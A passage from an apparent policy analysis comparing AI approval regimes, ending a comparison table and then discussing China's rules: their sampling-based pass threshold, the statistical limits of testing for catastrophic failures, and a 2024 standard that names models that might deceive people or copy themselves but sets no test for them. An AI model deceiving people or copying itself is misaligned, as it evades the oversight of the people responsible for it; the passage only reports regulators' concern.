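| **Must the developer submit tests?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Can officials stop public access?** | No | Yes, in effect | Yes |
| **Main concern** | Hacking ability | Foreign access to hacking ability | Prohibited content |
| **Are the test criteria public?** | No | No | Yes |

China's rules come closest to approval regulation in form, but they mostly address political control and consumer protection and would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. That 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased replies, but it is far too high for instructions that could start an epidemic. Even 1,000 acceptable answers in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000.

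The 2024 standard tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and to the use of AI for malware and for biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a dangerous model used only internally would not have to go through the assessment.
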